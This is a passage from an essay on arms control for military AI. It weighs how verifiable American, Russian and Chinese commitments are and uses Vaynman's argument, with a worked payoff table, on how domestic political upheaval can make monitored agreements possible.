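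American promises are not much more durable once a treaty is in force, because presidents have repeatedly withdrawn from arms control agreements without asking the Senate. The larger difference is that outsiders can find out more about American programs than about Russian or Chinese ones. Journalists revealed the Nevada plant, congressional auditors published awkward findings about military AI projects, and the Anthropic lawsuit made public some of what the company and the Pentagon had argued about in private. Groups that resist disclosure to foreigners often reveal a lot in domestic disputes with one another. In Russia and China, officials can punish people who speak up, so other governments have to rely more on spies and defectors. Russian and Chinese promises may therefore be harder to check than American ones, even if they are easier to obtain.

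Authoritarian leaders also have to negotiate with groups at home. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, where the constitution gave the military a special role in approving a naval treaty. The prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, forced the treaty through over the naval staff's objections. A nationalist shot him that November, and within a few years Japan had abandoned naval limits. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to Russia's secret biological weapons programme, but the military laboratories stayed closed to foreign visitors. Yeltsin may have been insincere, or he may have been unable to make his generals comply, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. A foreign government could not easily tell which explanation was right.

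In 2024 the Chinese Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers for corruption. If officers deceive Xi about money, they might also deceive him about software, and he could sincerely promise human control over weapons without knowing what every unit had installed. There is little public evidence of how Chinese or Russian officers and arms makers argue about AI weapons in private, so the strength of their resistance is largely a guess.

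### Political upheaval as an opening

Domestic politics can also make agreement more likely. Vaynman's book, published in 2026, argues that adversaries have more reason to sign arms control agreements when one of them goes through political volatility, meaning changes at home that might alter its foreign policy. Such changes make other governments less sure of their earlier opinion of it. The effect depends on what that opinion was:

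- Governments that trusted a state enough to rely on informal restraint begin to hedge. They want a written agreement with light monitoring, such as regular reports.
- Governments that expected a state to cheat, and so had no agreement with it, see a chance that it might comply. They may take the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring.

Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. Suppose informal restraint is worth 10 to a country if its rival is honest and −20 if the rival cheats. An agreement with annual reports is worth 9 or −12, because reports cost something but give some warning. One with inspections is worth 5 or −3, because inspectors reveal secrets but catch most cheating before it does much harm. No restraint at all is worth 0. The average values are then:

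| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Annual reports | Inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.9 | 4.2 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | Annual reports |
| 60% | −8.0 | −3.6 | 0.2 | Inspections |
| 90% | −17.0 | −9.9 | −2.2 | No restraint |

If upheaval raises the estimated chance that the rival will cheat from 10% to 30%, it leads to an agreement with reports. If upheaval lowers that chance from 90% to 60%, it leads to an agreement with inspections, even though the rival is still more likely than not to cheat.

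Vaynman's opening example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American officials disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos about Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses of 1986. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. She acknowledges that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, and Gorbachev had other reasons to want an agreement. The book also draws on a new collection of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. This is fewer than one a year, so most periods of upheaval must have passed without an agreement.

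Russia after 1991 fits Vaynman's argument fairly well. Western governments had expected Moscow to lie about biological weapons, but they became unsure, and in 1992 they agreed with Russia on visits to each other's sites. The events of 2001 fit less well. Three American administrations had supported more openness about biological work, as the Arms Control Association points out, but a newly elected one ended the talks. Vaynman's argument concerns how other governments react to a change, so it can still hold, but new leaders may simply want less arms control than their predecessors.

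American policy on military AI has been volatile, as the US reversal at the UN in 2025 showed. The Geneva expert group's mandate runs out in 2028, the year Americans elect Trump's successor. European allies that once took American restraint for granted might now prefer a written commitment with annual reports. The United States would still have to sign it, and it declined to join even the non-binding A Coruña declaration.

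Upheaval would have to lead to a treaty with intrusive monitoring between the United States and China or Russia, and autonomous drones are a poor subject for such a treaty. Suppose inspectors of drone software missed so much that facing a cheat was worth −8 to a country instead of −3. At a 60% chance of cheating, an agreement with inspections would then be worth −2.8, and the country would do better without it. A limit on large data centres, where inspectors can count chips, might benefit more from a change of leadership in one of the three countries. Russia's opening lasted only a few years, so a weapons ban could also benefit from the next one only if recorders for drones were already tested and ready.
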